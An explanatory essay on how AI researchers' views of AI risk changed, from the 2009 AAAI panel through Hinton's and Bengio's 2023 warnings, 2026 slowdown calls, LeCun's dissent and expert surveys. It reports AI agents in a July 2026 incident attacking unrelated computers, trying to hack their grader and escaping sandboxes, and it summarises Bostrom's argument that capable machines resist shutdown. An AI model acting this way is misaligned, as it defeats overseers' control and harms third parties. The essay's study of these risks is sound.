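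Shane Legg, who was closer to the field, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 to his former boss Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book about machines that could do many different things. The host of Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) says people then considered the subject what Legg called "the lunatic fringe". After reading one of Kurzweil's books, Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he has kept to that forecast for more than two decades. He told TIME in 2023 that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had thought he was "pretty crazy".

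Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. Many people found the idea "completely bonkers", so he used to raise it with job applicants to see how they reacted. DeepMind already had this general goal when it built its Atari player and AlphaGo, which were narrow systems.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Mainstream researchers first organised a response to worry about general AI before deep learning's successes. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, the field's main American society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), Horvitz said that with so many people talking about intelligent machines, "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". He compared excitement about the Singularity to some Christians'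 belief that they will be taken up to heaven in the Rapture.

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon; the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car Stanley had won a desert race in 2005. The panel also included Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who would all speak publicly about AI risk a few years later. Hinton and Yann LeCun were not on the panel, nor were Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil, whose ideas it had to assess.

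After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of AI and concerns about control, which dealt with the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup discussed shorter-term problems, including privacy, how to make machines explain their reasoning, and criminals who might use AI to learn about individuals and secretly act against them. David Waltz's subgroup, on ethics and law, considered who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly damage, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them.

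Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup recommended telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and moving attention to shorter-term challenges. The members still thought more research on how to verify what complex systems will do was worthwhile. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely its different versions were.

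Horvitz and Selman gave almost no argument for the low estimate. The closest they came was to contrast AI with genetics in 1975, when biologists had just learned to modify genes and had halted some experiments as a precaution. They wrote that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that its own scientists openly called that progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". The panel's calm therefore depended at least partly on the impression that AI was advancing slowly, so a few years of fast progress could undermine it.

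The newspaper headline made the panel sound more frightened than it was. Mitchell told the *Times* that the meeting had changed his thinking, but he now wanted to speak out mainly about the amount of personal data that companies were collecting. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised AI researchers to talk to the public early, before opinions hardened as they had over genetically modified food.

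### What changed Selman's assessment

About five years later, Selman described a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that in 2009 they had thought that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. Now progress appeared to be "accelerating dramatically". Selman listed several causes and said the most important was that machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years.

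Perception mattered so much because the rest of AI depended on it. A planning program cannot begin its search without a description of the world, such as "the cup is on the table and the cupboard is closed". Researchers had spent decades improving such methods while assuming that the description would "somehow" reach the program. But a real robot has only a camera, which produces a grid of numbers. No program could reliably turn those numbers into cups and cupboards, and Selman noted that even Stanley had driven "blind".

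Small improvements in perception can make a large difference to a robot because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a job has ten steps and the robot must recognise one object at each. If it is right 74% of the time, it completes all ten steps in about 5% of attempts (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). If it is right 93% of the time, it succeeds in about half. Older methods in the 2012 ImageNet contest were about 74% accurate and the 2014 winner about 93%, although the contest allowed five guesses per picture and a robot usually gets one.

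Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to the search, planning and decision-making methods they already had. Selman's example was RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned to recognise what people were doing from video, then used existing planning techniques to put together sequences of hundreds of actions. He suggested that combining old methods this way would be a "game changer", even without any new invention.

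He also thought deep learning supported Hans Moravec's view that AI had mainly needed better hardware, and he admitted that the field had not foreseen deep learning's success. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing in AI on an unprecedented scale.

Selman illustrated what remained unsolved with a sentence from Etzioni about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but programs of the time could not reliably work this out. (Current language models do it easily.) He also reported that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it. Biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments in a secure laboratory. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but face recognition was already in use, and self-driving cars needed much the same technology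 as the drones. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, possibly including a separate AI program to monitor the main one.

"A good fraction" is Selman's impression, not a count, but he had chaired the earlier panel and knew the people he was describing. He also gave a technical reason that other researchers could check.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the famous worriers

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued roughly as follows:

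1. A machine can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee good intentions.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable machine will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown.
3. People do not know how to write down everything they care about as a goal for a machine.
4. If a machine with a badly chosen goal is much more intelligent than its makers, they may be unable to correct the mistake afterwards.

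The textbook by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig gives a harmless example of the third step. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can do very well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly. Its owner can change the instruction, but Bostrom worried about machines that would prevent this.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on recent progress. He wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought other experts gave too little weight to the possibility that general AI would arrive late. The book could have appeared in 1997, though it probably would have had fewer readers among AI researchers, who then had little reason to think the subject would concern them in their careers.

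Other warnings did cite recent progress. In May 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They cited self-driving cars, Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as signs of what was coming. Watson was an odd choice, since it had done little to change expert opinion. That summer Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

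AI researchers could easily answer that Hawking and Musk were not experts. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), by the writer Ramez Naam on Marginal Revolution, made this point about them and Bill Gates, and quoted sceptics from inside the field. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, responded by listing prominent AI researchers who took the danger seriously. Alexander also noticed that the two camps wanted nearly the same thing, since many sceptics agreed with the worried researchers that a few people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic.

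### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. In early January 2015 it held a private meeting in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the meeting as a gathering of leading AI builders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers excluded journalists and promised that nobody would publish a participant's remarks without permission, so that people could speak freely.

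An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports more than 70 initial signatories. They included Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind, and Dietterich, by then president of AAAI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, alongside the researchers who had considered such warnings alarmist in 2009. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The letter eventually collected 11,251 signatures.

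The signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), are weaker evidence of worry than they appear. The letter calls for research on how to get the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It doesn't predict catastrophe, and someone who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could sign it. Its description of progress is also mild. The signatories agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily", whereas Galef (2015) wrote of "rapid progress" when announcing the letter to the press in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

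The argument about general AI is in a longer article with the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote with help from people at the meeting. They accepted that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of general AI in the foreseeable future. But they argued that the chance only had to be more than negligible to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. In symbols, spending an amount *c* makes sense if

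p × q × L > c

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause and *q* is the share of the danger that the research would remove. If *p* is 1% and research could remove a tenth of the danger, it would be worth spending up to a thousandth of the loss.

Russell and his co-authors argued that nobody should confidently call *p* negligible. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The example is good but selective, because AI's own history has more forecasts that failed by predicting progress too soon, including Herbert Simon's. Both kinds of failure are reasons to distrust confident forecasts, and the insurance argument depends only on that distrust. The value of *q* is harder to defend. Insurance companies know how to pay for a burnt house,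 but nobody in 2015 knew what general AI would look like or whether early research would apply to it.

### Dietterich and Horvitz

In October 2015, two members of the 2009 panel wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, even if they thought the risks "very small and far in the future". Dietterich and Horvitz saw slow, steady progress on separate pieces of intelligence, such as speech and vision, and "surprisingly little" on general intelligence. The paper appeared three years after AlexNet, so even people who knew the new results well could deny that those results amounted to progress towards general AI.

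Dietterich and Horvitz also gave the technical objection to an intelligence explosion that the 2009 report had lacked. They argued that a machine that redesigns itself would still run into the combinatorial explosion in learning and reasoning, however clever it is. This is a fair reason to doubt that ability could grow without bound, but it does not show that the limit is near human ability. People face the same limits and get by with approximations, and a machine might find better ones. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that self-design could still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

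They thought five nearer risks deserved more attention:

- programming errors
- cyberattacks on AI systems
- machines that follow instructions too literally
- badly managed handovers between machines and people
- damage to jobs and the distribution of wealth

The risk that a machine will follow instructions too literally is closely related to the risk Bostrom described. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car driving at 125 miles per hour. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are versions of this problem. They also thought that a system controlling weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

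Their probability estimate had hardly changed since 2009, but they now gave different advice. The panel had wanted to reassure the public, whereas Dietterich and Horvitz wanted deeper study of superintelligence, followed by safety measures if researchers found a significant risk. Horvitz also wanted this study because he was concerned that premature fear might slow or stop useful research. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo about a programme of AI studies he had proposed to Stanford, Horvitz (2014) wrote that anxieties about AI "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". A scientist could therefore support the study of loss of control mainly in the hope of showing that it would not happen.

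### Faster progress without danger

To conclude from faster progress that AI is dangerous, a person also has to believe that success at narrow tasks is leading towards general AI, that general AI would be hard to control, and that it will come soon enough to matter now. Many researchers accepted that progress was faster but rejected at least one of these other beliefs.

Andrew Ng is the clearest case of a researcher who knew about the progress in AI but did not think its dangers were worth working on yet. He had helped to start Google's deep learning research and was running Baidu's. He also took general AI seriously as a goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a later letter to readers, he calls it one of the grandest challenges of our time and recalls co-organising a workshop on human-level AI in the 2000s, when the topic was already controversial. But in 2015 he said that he did not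 work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought there might be a problem one day, but saw no way to do anything useful about it yet. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, doubted that general AI would be hard to control. He complained that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a program can be extremely good at solving problems and still have no will of its own. This is a good objection to films in which a computer becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but a weaker one to Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine does damage by pursuing a goal that people gave it. Engineers also often have good commercial reasons to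 let a program act without asking.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements over whether general AI will transform society are about the history and future of technological change, not the systems themselves. That fits Ng and Russell, who knew the same results but drew different lessons for planning. It fits Selman less well, because he changed his assessment when the systems changed.

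In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a poll. AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the 80 replies:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
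|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the results in September under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell had taken part in the poll and was one of the 54. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not about its dangers, which an earlier survey used by Bostrom had covered. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change that are more than 25 years away. They added that the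 same replies could have produced the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

That headline would have been misleading too. A Fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have had 2045 or 2500 in mind, and 113 of the 193 Fellows did not reply. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not withdraw his conclusion. His poll is reasonable evidence that few senior AI researchers in early 2016 expected superintelligence before the 2040s, but it cannot show how many of them thought superintelligence would be dangerous.

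## Why did some leading AI researchers begin to warn of danger after 2022?

Large language models led Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to revise their forecasts for AI. In 2015 Hinton thought AI would not match the human brain until at least 2070. By 2023 he thought it might overtake people within five to 20 years, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, revised his forecast around the same time. LeCun saw the same systems and was not worried.

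### One program for many tasks

Earlier systems each did one job. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. The formal goal of a language model's training is just as narrow. Backpropagation adjusts the model's weights only to improve its prediction of the next piece of text.

Guessing well takes many skills, however, because people write about almost everything. The model needs some French to continue "The French for *cheese* is", and it needs to infer what a half-finished computer program is for to continue writing it. A user can therefore set a task by writing text whose natural continuation is the answer. Companies then train the model further on examples of helpful replies, so users can just ask for what they want.

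OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built in this way, in November 2022. People used it to translate, summarise novels and write computer code, and within two months it had 100 million users, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile of Hinton. A more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023.

These models are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. They learn from one task with one score, but people can use them for thousands of tasks that nobody chose in advance. In 2023 they still made frequent factual mistakes and were a long way from doing everything a person can. But people could no longer argue that general AI was remote because every system did only one thing.

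Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told Lambert that for most of his 17-year career it "hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI" (*Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, 2023). He had since noticed that language models improved in a very regular way as companies added data and computing power. This suggested to him that the models' remaining faults were matters of degree, which adding more of both would reduce.

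### Hinton's two reasons

In 2015 Hinton had already told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Lambert asked why this had not been cause enough for alarm at the time, Hinton replied that people care more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes. So he had accepted the argument for danger by 2015, and later changed his mind about how soon the danger would come.

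Geoffrey Hinton's earlier estimate of when AI would surpass human intelligence rested on a belief he had held for about 50 years, that computer models were weaker than the brain and would stay so for the foreseeable future. He abandoned that belief after a project on reducing AI's energy use. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while by one estimate ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day, as much as 3.5 million brains (though it was also answering millions of people). Hinton tried to design networks that learned more as a brain does. They needed less power, but they learned less well and were slow to transfer what they had learned. He told Toronto Life that he "suddenly decided" he had been wrong about which kind of intelligence was better.

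One of his reasons was that digital networks can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a network, all with the same weights, and gives each copy a different book. Each copy *i* works out how its own error Eᵢ would change with each weight. The computers average the results and make the same change in every copy:

w ← w − η × (1/1000) Σᵢ ∂Eᵢ/∂w

All 1,000 copies have now learned something from all 1,000 books, although each has read only one. People cannot share what they learn this way, because no two brains have the same connections, and a connection strength that is useful in one brain would not work in another. They have to teach each other with words, which Hinton called "a long, painful process" in a talk reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

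Hinton also said that whenever one copy of a model learns anything, all the others know it. This is true during training, but ChatGPT's weights do not change while people are using it, so a fact one user gives it does not immediately reach the other copies.

His other reason was that backpropagation may be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. He estimated that ChatGPT has around one trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, of which perhaps ten trillion store knowledge. Yet he thought such models held a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. If these estimates are roughly right, a network stores about 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does.

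This comparison leaves out that a language model needs far more words than a child does. Backpropagation seems very good at compressing a huge amount of text into relatively few connections, while the brain learns more from less experience. Hinton's figures are therefore a good reason to expect machines to know more than people, but a weaker reason to expect them to learn a new job as quickly.

Hinton's argument for why clever machines could be dangerous was much the same as Bostrom's. Lambert objected that nobody knows whether these systems have motives. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing models, if any, are unknown, but still expected them to seek control as a way to achieve the goals people set.

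His confidence varied widely, even within one conversation. He told Lambert "we're toast", but also that the only conclusion he was confident about was that there was something to worry about. In April 2025, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He also thought general AI might arrive within ten years.

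### Bengio's essays

In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" that had produced systems able to trick people into thinking they were talking to a person, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral" and that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

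Bengio went further that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He now called this short-sighted, and wrote that he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now gave it a 90% chance of arriving in five to 20 years.

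A BBC headline in May 2023 said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Lambert's article in the *New Statesman* repeated the word. Bengio wrote in the essay that he had never said it to anyone, and that he had been trying to describe how hard it is to accept that work you thought would help people might do great harm.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Like Hinton, he thought digital machines had advantages over biological ones, but his case for acting relied more on uncertainty than on this comparison. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made the same insurance argument in 2015, and Bengio now made it believing that superhuman AI might be only a few years away.

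Yoshua Bengio has since become more worried. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that Hinton's warning was a "thunderclap", because people in this debate rarely change sides. A reversal like Hinton's, Bengio's or, in the same year, Hofstadter's shows which new evidence persuaded a well-informed person, so others can check whether it should have. But it doesn't show how common the view is, because researchers whose views had not changed received far less attention than Hinton, who had more than a thousand interview requests within months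 of changing his mind.

### Four public statements

Researchers also issued joint statements, which asked for quite different things.

| Date | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | more than 27,000 people by early May, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| May 2023 | Governments and others should make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | hundreds of researchers and public figures, led by Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of leading AI companies |
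| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | more than 800 people at first, including Hinton, Bengio, politicians and celebrities |
| July 2026 | The US government should support work on ways to slow automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily". The institute's March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, described labs "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes this passage.

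People could sign the letter without expecting superhuman machines soon. It also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and Gary Marcus signed it although he thought language models were unreliable and far from general AI. No lab paused. Hinton, who did not sign, said in the talk Brown reported that stopping might be rational but was unlikely, since companies compete with each other and so do countries.

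In a single sentence, the signatories of the May 2023 statement declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete, a publication about AI, notes that Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other top AI companies. The sentence gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about those could still sign it. Still, "extinction" is a much stronger word than the "potential pitfalls" of 2015, and the signatories included people building the systems.

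The October 2025 statement went furthest by calling for a prohibition. Its list of signatories was also the least specialised, so it is better evidence of how widely the worry had spread than of what AI researchers thought.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the most specialised signatories. The 1,171 include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks for the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

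In a personal comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". In 2009 the AAAI panel had recommended reassuring the public that such an explosion was unlikely. Gao and the other signatories work with the most advanced systems, which gives their warning some weight. But they chose to sign, so they can't be treated as a representative sample of staff at these companies, let alone of AI researchers in general.

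### The slowdown calls of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but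 Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group that misbehaved in the same way could take over the entire internet.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so he did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the pause letter's signatories had asked for the right thing three years too early. They could reply that someone had to start preparing before dangerous systems existed.

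Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that progress should be slower, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, but he rejected a full pause.

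David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, for example by making them so expensive to follow that small competitors give up. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had made a similar accusation in September, writing that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, as quoted in Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

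The critics have some evidence of self-interest. Amodei wrote that coordination would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed, so the charge is a reason to examine the details of a law rather than to think AI is safe. The charge is also weak against Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, though funding for Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, does depend on governments taking his worry seriously.

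The critics do not all want the same thing either. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks was happy for companies to slow down voluntarily, and preferred to make them pay for any harm their products cause. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about ordinary accidents, but less reason to avoid a disaster too big for any company to pay for. On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues for regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

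Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the United States could manage without losing its lead over China. Lifland therefore wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

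### LeCun and other dissenters

In 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "no doubt" that machines would one day surpass people. But he thought language models were "missing something big", because they lack the understanding of how the world works that babies and animals have. He called an AI takeover very unlikely and fairly easy to prevent. He also said that Hinton had started thinking about the subject only a couple of months earlier, and that Hinton's predictions about jobs had been "totally wrong".

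Hinton told Lambert that his main disagreement with LeCun was over whether ChatGPT understands what it says. LeCun thought that understanding the world requires acting on it. Hinton replied that, by this standard, astrophysicists could not understand black holes, because they cannot act on them. This only partly answers LeCun, since astrophysicists spend their childhoods handling ordinary objects before they study black holes.

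Three years later, LeCun has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he told Forlini that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He thought OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked, and had got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. He also thought that many people in AI safety had an agenda, and that executives who say AI could kill everyone were frightening the public and damaging their own industry.

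If LeCun is right about the agents, they are an example of the problem Dietterich and Horvitz described in 2015, machines that follow instructions too literally. A program whose only goal is a high score may be able to get one by attacking whatever does the scoring. A better sandbox would probably have stopped these agents. Amodei fears that sandboxes will be harder to build as agents get better at breaking into computers, and LeCun's confidence depends on engineers staying ahead of the agents.

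LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October, as Park (2026) reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already collected. He also argued that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so no system can suddenly appear with the power to rule people.

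LeCun's exception for mathematics and software matters because AI research consists largely of both. A machine would need those skills to speed up the development of its successors, which is the danger *Pacing the Frontier* warns of. LeCun can answer that a faster programmer still would not understand the physical world, and that this will take a different kind of AI, one that can predict what will happen next in its surroundings. He now runs a company, AMI Labs, that is trying to build it, which gives him a commercial interest too. In June he was raising $1 billion for the company while warning that the big AI labs faced a "bubble explosion", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

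Other researchers agreed that language models were impressive but had different worries, or few worries at all. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, told Lambert in 2023 that bias was a more immediate problem than extinction, because companies already used AI to help decide who gets a job or a loan. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. David Barber, who directed an AI centre at University College London, was not persuaded by the arguments about runaway intelligence, because people "don't give these systems the agency" to carry out such threats. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but companies have since built agents that can act for hours without human input.

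## What do surveys show about AI researchers' changing expectations?

Surveys can reach researchers who have never spoken publicly about where AI is heading, as well as those who have chosen to, such as Hinton, Bengio and the signatories of open letters. In these surveys, researchers' forecasts of when machines will be able to outperform people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Their estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise at the same time.

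### Polls before and during the rise of deep learning

In 1972, the year before the Lighthill report, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce his results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The most common answer, from a quarter of them, was that machines were more than 50 years away from adult human-level intelligence. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial, even though the field hardly discussed the subject.

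At a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked participants to vote on when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 were for "never".

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a poll between November 2012 and May 2013, just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040. But 115 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller had organised or hosted, alone or with Bostrom, including one devoted to general AI. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the median was 2050.

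### The main surveys

Later surveys avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first with colleagues in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two more, from 2022 and 2023. In between, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey in 2019. (Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows does not fit the series, because he asked about superintelligence.)

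| Survey and dates | Sample | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, Nov 2012 – May 2013 | 170 responses from four groups | 31% | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | mean 18% (most-cited authors: 8%) |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | median 5% |
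| Zhang and colleagues, Sept–Oct 2019 and March 2020 | 524 authors from the same two conferences, 296 with usable forecasts | 20% | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | median 2% |
| Grace and colleagues, June–Aug 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 17% | same as 2016 | 2060 | median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, Oct 2023 | 2,778 authors from five conferences and a journal | 15% | same as 2016 | 2047 | median 5%, mean 9% |

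The dates in the table need some explanation. Each researcher gave three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these points, Fᵢ(t), which is researcher *i*'s probability that machines will reach the goal by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all N researchers:

F(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The table gives the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Individual answers vary enormously, so that year does not represent a consensus. The type of curve used also always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that machines will never reach that level. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 16.5% of respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would be 90%.

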